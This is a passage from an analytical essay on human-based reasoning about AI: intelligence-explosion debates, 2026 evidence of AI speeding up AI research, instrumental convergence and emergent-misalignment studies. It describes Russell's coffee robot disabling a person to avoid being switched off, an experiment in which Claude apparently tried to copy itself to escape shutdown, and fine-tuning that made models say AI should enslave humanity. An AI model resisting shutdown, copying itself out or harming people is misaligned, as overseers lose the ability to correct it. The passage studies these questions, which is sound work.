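6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

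That is about 36 times the raw figure for a human upbringing. Meta released the model in 2024, the year Yudkowsky gave for AI at the level of the village idiot.

This match is weak evidence for the upbringing anchor, because Cotra's anchors ran from 10^24 to 10^41 and one of them was likely to be fairly close to whatever happened. Even if the computation used in training grew fourfold every year, it would take 28 years to go from the lowest anchor to the highest. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky that he valued the report mainly for setting rough bounds on when such AI might arrive. The anchors are better suited to that, because someone who doubts that AI needs to repeat all of evolution can still treat evolution's computation as a generous upper limit.

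## Self-improvement

Moravec and Cotra projected how quickly people would improve computers and algorithms. If AI systems did more of that work, progress would depend partly on how capable those systems were and could speed up as they improved.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic case in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

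Good's argument uses almost no facts about human psychology, so it avoids most of the mistakes in human-based inference. But it has a gap, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one much better than itself. If the first machine has an ability of 1 and its successors add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, ability keeps rising but never reaches 2. An intelligence explosion also requires that the gains stay large and don't take too long to find.

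Chollet disputed the idea in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", and Yudkowsky wrote MIRI's reply. Both used humans as evidence, though Chollet argued from civilisation as a whole as well as from individuals.

### What individual people have not done

Chollet points out that none of the billions of humans who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He expects civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually, but thinks such an AI, working alone, would be no more able than a person to build something greater than itself.

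Yudkowsky replies that Chollet's argument assumes a general rule that once civilisation has worked hard on a problem, no single agent can get much further. Chess and Go programs broke that rule. It could still hold for designing AI, but Chollet would have to explain why. Yudkowsky also mentions that Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and discussed their moves in an online forum. People who have to communicate in words don't combine into one enormous brain, so having a billion brains may be less of an advantage than it sounds.

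This reply succeeds. Another explanation for the human record is that hardly any of those billions of people tried, since nobody had a computer before the 1940s.

Chollet next objects that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of the problems that others think unsolvable. Yudkowsky first quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's answer, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?", then points out that none of these men had a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than normal. Human brains are so uniform that comparing clever people with average ones covers a very small range. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that people can't reach the Moon.

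That means the objection does not establish an upper limit on intelligence. A weaker version still holds, because clever people also need money, allies and laboratories to get much done, and an AI would need some of the same things.

Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Many people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, yet none of them has found a way to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than exceeding the human maximum. Chiang then imagines that it takes an IQ of 300 to raise anyone's intelligence at all. A person with that IQ might be able to raise others only to 200. Those people could not raise anyone else's intelligence, so the gains would plateau.

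That no one can raise people's IQs is weak evidence about whether machines can improve themselves. Brains are very hard to alter safely, whereas engineers replace one AI model with a better one several times a year. But the imagined plateau is a fair answer to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it describes a mind that can improve others but cannot exceed its own intelligence.

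Chiang's example of a compiler is better evidence, because it involves software. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler makes the resulting program faster. It can also compile its own source code, which gives a faster compiler. Doing this again gains nothing, because the new compiler follows the same rules as the old one and produces the same output. So a program's ability to rewrite itself isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, because each version also has to find improvements that the previous version couldn't.

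### Which human limits apply to a machine

A person who wants to become more intelligent can't edit their own brain or experiment on a copy of it. Anything they learn has to pass to the next generation through speech, writing and years of schooling. As Yudkowsky puts it, people start from scratch with each birth instead of copying and pasting what others know.

An AI with access to its weight files can change the weights, but it can't identify which ones to change. Chiang notes that biologists have mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm and still can't fully explain its behaviour. A leading model has trillions of weights, and neither its developers nor the model can read them like a blueprint. A person is in nearly the same position with their own brain. However, a model can help produce a better model without understanding its own weights. It can write training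 code, prepare data or suggest a new design, and the training program then computes the new model's weights.

The ability to copy AI models makes a much clearer difference. Once a company has a model that can do a research task, it can run as many copies as it can afford. Human researchers take decades to raise and educate, and nobody can copy an exceptional one such as John von Neumann.

Developers still often pretrain a new design from scratch, but they do this once for each generation of models, while people teach every child from scratch.

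An AI with an idea for a better training method would still usually have to test it by experiment, though, as a person would, and a large experiment needs just as many chips whoever thought of it. The next good idea may also be harder to find than the last, whether the researcher is a person or an AI.

### What civilisation has done

Chollet thinks intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, in its books, tools and institutions, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could have done little with their gifts. He thinks people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do, and that the same would be true of a superhuman AI.

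Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee's surroundings limit it too, yet people still became much more capable than chimpanzees. He also asks whether AI research would take just as long if the researchers thought a thousand times faster. He grants that they would have to wait for computers, so progress might be only 50 times faster.

Yudkowsky's reply partly succeeds here. Language models have already absorbed much of human culture, so needing culture won't hold them back as it would a person raised alone. But they still depend on other parts of civilisation, such as chip factories and power stations, which faster thinking doesn't directly speed up. Chollet predicts that such bottlenecks will squash any self-improvement. Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to get around many of them, much as the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. The economy's growth shows that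 bottlenecks needn't be permanent, but people took centuries to get around them.

Chollet's most serious objection is that science already improves itself, since scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones, yet it advances at a steady pace. He says physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. The number of scientists rose enormously over the century, so each one apparently contributed less.

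Yudkowsky broadly accepts this about recent science and mostly blames human bureaucracies. This is his weakest reply, because he offers little evidence for it. His reply to Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice is stronger, because the world economy has done so for a long time. But exponential growth isn't necessarily an explosion, since an economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

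### A model of the feedback

A simple equation separates steady progress from an explosion. Let A be the ability of the best AI systems, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows each year at the rate

growth of A = 0.5 × A^r

The exponent r is the strength of the feedback. Better AI does research faster, which raises r, but later improvements are harder to find, which lowers it. If r is 0, the two effects cancel out and ability rises by the same amount every year, which is how Chollet says science progresses.

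| Years | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7.39 | unbounded |

Ability grows exponentially when r is 1, and when r is 1.5 it passes every finite number by the end of the fourth year. In reality, some limit the equation leaves out, such as the supply of electricity, would stop this growth before then.

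After one year, the four cases range only from 1.5 to 1.78. Ordinary errors in measuring AI progress would make them hard to tell apart at that point, even though they lead to very different results three years later.

We can learn very little about r from individual people, because nobody has improved their own mind and then used the improved mind to improve it further. The record of science and AI research is more useful because it shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. But scientists had much the same brains in 2000 as in 1900, so the record shows less about what happens when the researchers improve as well.

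Yudkowsky's comparison of people with chimpanzees has a similar weakness. He uses it to answer arguments that seem to rule out any great increase in intelligence, and it works well as a counterexample. But he also infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that increases in brain size brought larger and larger benefits. The causal check applies to this biological analogy too. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', but people also have language and can build on what earlier generations learned. If most of the human advantage came from language and culture, that gain may be possible only once, and language models already have it.

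### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't given good enough reasons to expect such fast growth to last so long. One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that looked at Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

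This is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that r must be low. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that period, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before (1.15^21 is about 19). If each doubling also increased the amount of research by more than 15%, progress would speed up. Better chips don't increase the number of human researchers, but they might increase the number of AI researchers, because a company with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies. The 15% figure is for chips, and AI algorithms could be harder or easier to improve.

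Thorstad also argues that ability rises slowly even when resources grow fast. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in Elo rating. But this depends on the scale. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies the expected ratio of game points won to game points lost by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in that ratio. A value for r means little unless we specify what A measures. The natural choice for forecasting self-improvement is how fast a system can do AI research.

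His point about bottlenecks is more difficult to answer. Suppose AI does a fraction p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as slow as before. If the parts have to follow one another, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If p is 90%, even an infinitely fast AI makes the project only ten times faster. Yudkowsky's guess that researchers thinking a thousand times faster would make 50 times as much progress implies that about 2% of the work can't be sped up. That share seems low for a field in which researchers spend weeks waiting for training runs, though he expected the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments.

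A bottleneck can also change. If computing power is scarce, a better AI may find experiments that use less of it, and much of the progress in AI has come from algorithms that do more with the same chips. The formula gives the limit on progress from a fixed bottleneck, so it can't be used to predict how long the bottleneck will stay fixed.

### AI's part in AI research in 2026

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude had written a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this increase that AI coding agents at least doubled what each researcher got done. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

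The use of agents has also grown rapidly at OpenAI. In May, the company's agents did half a working day of work per researcher each day, and by October they did 5.7 working days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Some of this rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Naam calculates that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can do reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

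People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Agents seldom did high-level planning in the first eight months of the year, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

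A public contest gives a rough idea of how well AI finds such improvements by itself. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and over about two years they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain. It then let six AI models try, with up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while some older models gained nothing. By METR's estimate, people would gain about 4% for $10,000. METR didn't test the newest models.

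### The fall in pretraining loss

If AI is improving AI, pretraining is one place to look for the effect. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity on a set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity is the average of the loss that developers minimise in pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

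Researchers at METR fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, which is a reason not to see it as the start of an explosion. OpenAI also says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

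The ratio of seven also depends on an unusually slow period before 2026. OpenAI's pretraining made little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and most of the gains in those years came from later stages of training. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that progress then jumped because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a fairer comparison. The fall from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026 averages roughly 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that.

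A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks and shows a much smaller change at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This is only 17% faster, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison understates any acceleration.

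OpenAI thinks many advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. It bases this on its models' sudden success in mathematics, and notes that deep-learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. But it acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and that a training method that works in a small trial may fail in a large one.

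### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than twice as fast.

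METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doesn't think they explain why it lasted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a reason to take such causes seriously. It describes an earlier acceleration, on three of four measures, that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and can be explained without AI systems doing research.

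Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

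In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company might be progressing only twice as fast. By the bottleneck formula, making 55% of the work 12 times faster doubles the overall speed. Making that 55% infinitely fast would raise the overall speed only to 2.2 times the original, so a much larger acceleration would require AI to take over the rest of the work, such as choosing which experiments to run with scarce computing power.

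METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and isn't confident in this conclusion.

The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that AI contributed to progress, perhaps accounting for most of the acceleration at Anthropic and a smaller part of the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. We can infer little about r from it. A doubling could come from AI tools that help once, as Chiang's compiler does, or from the early stage of a process that keeps getting faster. The next few generations of models should help distinguish these possibilities. If OpenAI was mostly using up a backlog of human research, its loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas strong feedback would make progress speed up further even after the backlog is gone.

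## Upbringing, drives and values

How capable an AI becomes is a separate matter from what it does with its abilities. Parents are similarly unsure what a growing child will do with its abilities, but children usually turn out well if they receive affection, good examples and correction. Some people therefore hope that an AI will turn out good if its developers raise it well.

### What a child brings to its upbringing

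Good care works partly because children have emotional reactions that parents guide but don't have to create. Babies grow attached to whoever looks after them, toddlers often get upset when someone else is hurt, and within a few years most children feel ashamed when people they love disapprove of them.

Similar care can have different results when inherited reactions differ. In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and colleagues in Budapest gave dogs and hand-raised wolves an impossible task. The dogs soon looked back at the person with them, while the wolves mostly kept trying.

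A neural network starts with none of these social reactions. Scolding changes a child's behaviour partly by making the child feel ashamed. When a model's answer gets a low score, the training program adjusts the weights to make similar answers less likely. This training may still produce good behaviour, but the success of ordinary parents is no evidence that it will.

The network also lacks the inherited basis for holding a grudge. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that needs 512 gigabytes of memory to control a city's traffic. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI registers that it now has too little memory to predict traffic properly. To take the attack personally, it would have to group its memory, software and goals as "me" and work out that the attacker meant to harm that thing. People do this without effort, but a machine would have to learn it.

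### The dispute over drives

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accuses people who fear an AI takeover of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that intelligence finds means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human despots got their goals from natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans.

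In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our ancestors to dominate others and so have more children. AI never went through natural selection, they argue, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct. They add that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

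The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already described how a machine could behave like this without any such instinct. Omohundro (2008) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers take special care, it will resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off, and will try to copy itself onto other machines. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would have a reason to rob banks, since money would buy it chess books and tutors.

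Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged. He thinks Omohundro's word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive.

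Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and he also warns against anthropomorphism. An AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. But Pinker concludes that a machine would have no reason to seize power unless someone gave it one, while Bostrom thinks almost any goal could give it a reason.

Bostrom's argument doesn't project human traits onto machines, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to primates. Zador and LeCun are right that machines lack one cause of human ambition, but machines could still acquire ambition in another way.

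The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this to LeCun with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing else matters to it. There is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot can prevent this by disabling the person. Its expected rewards are

leave the person alone: 0.99  
disable the person: 1

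The robot does best by disabling the person, and would even if the risk were one in a million. LeCun replied that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful robot without safeguards. A penalty of more than 0.01 for disabling someone would make this robot leave the person alone. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, as Facebook did when it maximised clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had later changed the objective.

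By this stage the disagreement is about whether developers will notice and correct a bad objective in time, rather than about human nature. Pinker expected plenty of time because he thought AI progress was "hype-defyingly slow", which is no longer a reasonable description.

Instrumental convergence also has limits. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to preserve those desires and keep its options open, but he found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so they could do better or worse than a random choice would.

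AI may still undergo some selection, since companies keep the models that customers like and retire the others. But *The Selfish Machine* compares this with domestication, in which people choose which animals breed and can favour docility. The same process turned wolves into dogs. The danger would be greater if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, because selection would then favour the systems that spread best.

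### A test that can't separate the explanations

Geoffrey Hinton has described an experiment with Anthropic's Claude as showing that such systems "want to survive like we do". According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the researchers had instructed the model to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email explaining that it was being shut down because the company no longer wanted this, and describing how it might copy itself to a new server.

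When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude had a survival instinct, he gave an argument about subgoals instead. This argument is better than his original remark, but the experiment doesn't establish it either. The model may have reasoned that it had to survive to promote renewable energy, but it may also have been obeying an extreme instruction or continuing a story that plainly led to an escape. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by removing the instruction about renewable energy and the hint about the server, one at a time. If the model still tried to escape without any goal to protect, the argument about subgoals would not explain the attempt.

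### Drexler's objection to the rational agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler accuses Bostrom's side of a subtler anthropomorphism. The rational agent in these arguments has no human emotions, but economists and mathematicians devised it as an idealised human decision-maker. Drexler thinks it still resembles a person in being one continuous individual that pursues goals in the world. An AI system could instead be a collection of services that run when someone needs them and then stop.

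People often defend the rational-agent model with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as if it is maximising the expected value of some measure of how good each outcome is. Drexler points out that a system that never does anything also meets these conditions, as does one that acts only once. The theorem therefore can't show that an intelligent system will have ambitions.

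The model's human origin doesn't refute it, though. Geometry began with measuring land, and it also works for planetary orbits. Drexler's stronger objection is that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, as Bostrom says, then a superhuman system can have a small goal that it soon completes. A translation program, for example, has no use for a bank account, however well it translates. Drexler concludes that instrumental convergence applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that nearly all practical work can be done as limited tasks.

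This is right about the translation program but too optimistic about limited tasks in general. The coffee robot's task is limited too, but it still has a reason to disable the person until the coffee arrives. The translation program is safer because it only turns one text into another and doesn't choose among actions in the world. Companies now sell agents that work for hours with access to computers and the internet, and these are more like the robot.

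In a related objection, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* that instrumental convergence treats AI too much like an evolved organism, whereas people control the goals of a properly designed system. Omohundro could accept this, since he said only that the drives appear unless designers counteract them, but the two would still disagree about how easy proper design is.

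### Vengeful machines and human text

Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AI to destroy humanity unless people stop its development. On If Anyone Builds It, they reject one argument that would help their case, which is that AIs would resent working hard for no pay and take revenge. They say a machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuits that make people vengeful or give them a sense of fairness. They also reject the idea that an AI would destroy humanity blindly, like a runaway lawnmower. They think a capable AI would know what its operators meant, but they fear it wouldn't care.

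Resentment doesn't follow from intelligence, but a language model could learn from human text to act resentful, just as it could learn to retaliate. Bostrom noted that an AI might inherit human motives if engineers made it by copying a human brain. A language model inherits far less than such a copy would, but its training text includes many stories about robots that rebel against their owners.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining (2026)* explains why a model might learn whole characters from text. It defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents. Someone who knows a writer is sarcastic can better predict the next sentence, so pretraining favours a network that works out what kind of person is writing. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining (2026)*, researchers looked for four personas, including an evil one, at 17 points during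 the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. The internal patterns for these personas appeared early and stayed stable.

Models also learn to recognise emotions before developers train them to be assistants. *Whether, Not Which (2026)* reports that researchers could detect emotional content in models' internal activity as accurately before this training as after it. Recognising emotions is weaker than empathy, since a con artist may also be very good at recognising fear. Still, a model that has learned how kind people respond to fear has some knowledge it can use to behave kindly, even without the reactions a child is born with.

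### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed how strongly a narrow lesson can affect a model's general behaviour. They gave finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, a little more training, called fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* describes the training set as 6,000 examples of insecure code, which has weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

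The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

They also trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so it depended on the apparent purpose of writing the code as well as on the code's flaws.

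In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the effect after fine-tuning on several kinds of bad data besides code, and after reinforcement learning. It also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so removing that training can't be the only cause. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

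### Explaining a model by the characters it has learned

In 2026, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks proposed a general explanation called the persona selection model. As *Where is the Mind? (2026)* describes it, pretraining gives an AI model many characters, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the others, which remain available.

A simplified calculation shows how this could explain emergent misalignment. Suppose that a model starts with a 1% chance of playing a malicious programmer and a 99% chance of playing a helpful one. The malicious programmer writes insecure code half the time, and the helpful one does so 1% of the time. Each insecure example is then 50 times as likely to come from the malicious programmer, so after n examples

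odds of the malicious programmer = (1 / 99) × 50^n

The probability rises from 1% to 34% after one example and to 96% after two. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, both programmers are equally likely to write it, and the probability stays at 1%. This matches the result for the security course.

The calculation also predicts a larger change than the one observed. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o still answered most of the unrelated questions acceptably, so fine-tuning doesn't cleanly replace one character with another.

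There is good evidence that something like a persona is involved in emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns, or features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the misalignment. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment (2026)*, the feature is active when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

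*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* goes further by intervening during training. The researchers found a small set of internal patterns in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these patterns from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful training made it misaligned in up to 45.4% of cases. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, although it comes from one fairly small model.

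The source of the patterns is less clear. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that cause misalignment. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did. Villainous stories may supply the character, but a model seems much more likely to adopt it after training on examples of an assistant answering as that character would.

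*Story Imprinting (2026)* suggests an exception. It fine-tuned models only on stories about human characters, and some of the characters' traits spread to the assistant. Many of these traits were arbitrary, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. The persona selection model doesn't easily explain them, because pretraining is unlikely to have produced a character with that habit. The fine-tuned models may have learned that friendly, helpful characters in the stories do this, and extended it to the assistant because it is also friendly and helpful. This resemblance could also explain why these stories had an effect when the villain stories in the other study did not.

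Other critics accept that personas matter but think the theory leaves too much out. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona (2026)* objects that it doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether the persona will explain everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse* proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. If so, some bad behaviour comes from that damage, and asking what sort of person would behave that way could mislead.

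The persona selection model supports a limited use of anthropomorphism. Someone who asked what kind of person would secretly sabotage a customer's code could have guessed that training a language model to do so would affect more than its code. This reasoning relies on what the language model learned from human writing, so it doesn't require the model to have human emotions. It would be much less useful for an AI that learned without human text, such as AlphaGo Zero.

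### How far the comparison with upbringing holds

The security-course experiment is the best support for the comparison with child-rearing. A student who writes insecure code for a class learns something different from an employee who secretly writes it to harm customers. Developers, like parents, therefore have to consider what kind of character the behavior they teach implies.

But a well-raised adult's character is much more stable than a model's. An honest programmer who was persuaded to write insecure code would not normally start praising dictators, and a few hundred good examples would not reform a hardened criminal. A model's good behaviour after ordinary training seems closer to a role it has learned to prefer than to a character formed by years of attachment and shame. Subliminal learning, where it works, is another difference, because parents do not pass on preferences, such as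 a love of owls, through lists of numbers.

One possible remedy is to shape an assistant's persona from the beginning of pretraining, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* proposes. The paper warns that an assistant made from fragments of many people's personas may value things nobody intended. Starting earlier would resemble upbringing more closely in its timing, but the network would still lack a child's inherited reactions.

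Another approach is to teach models the reasons behind their principles. In October 2026, OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. It expects more capable models to need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Parents explain their rules for much the same reason, since a child who knows why hitting is wrong may also see why an unfamiliar kind of cruelty is wrong. The security-course result makes this approach plausible because it shows that the purpose behind an action affects what a model learns from it. But that experiment tested a change of context, and a model could learn to recite good reasons without acting on them.

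Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same good behaviour and teaching only one of them the reasons for it. They could compare the copies in situations that the training didn't cover, then fine-tune both on insecure code. If the copy that had learned the reasons wrote insecure code but otherwise kept behaving well, its values would have the kind of stability that parents hope for in their children.
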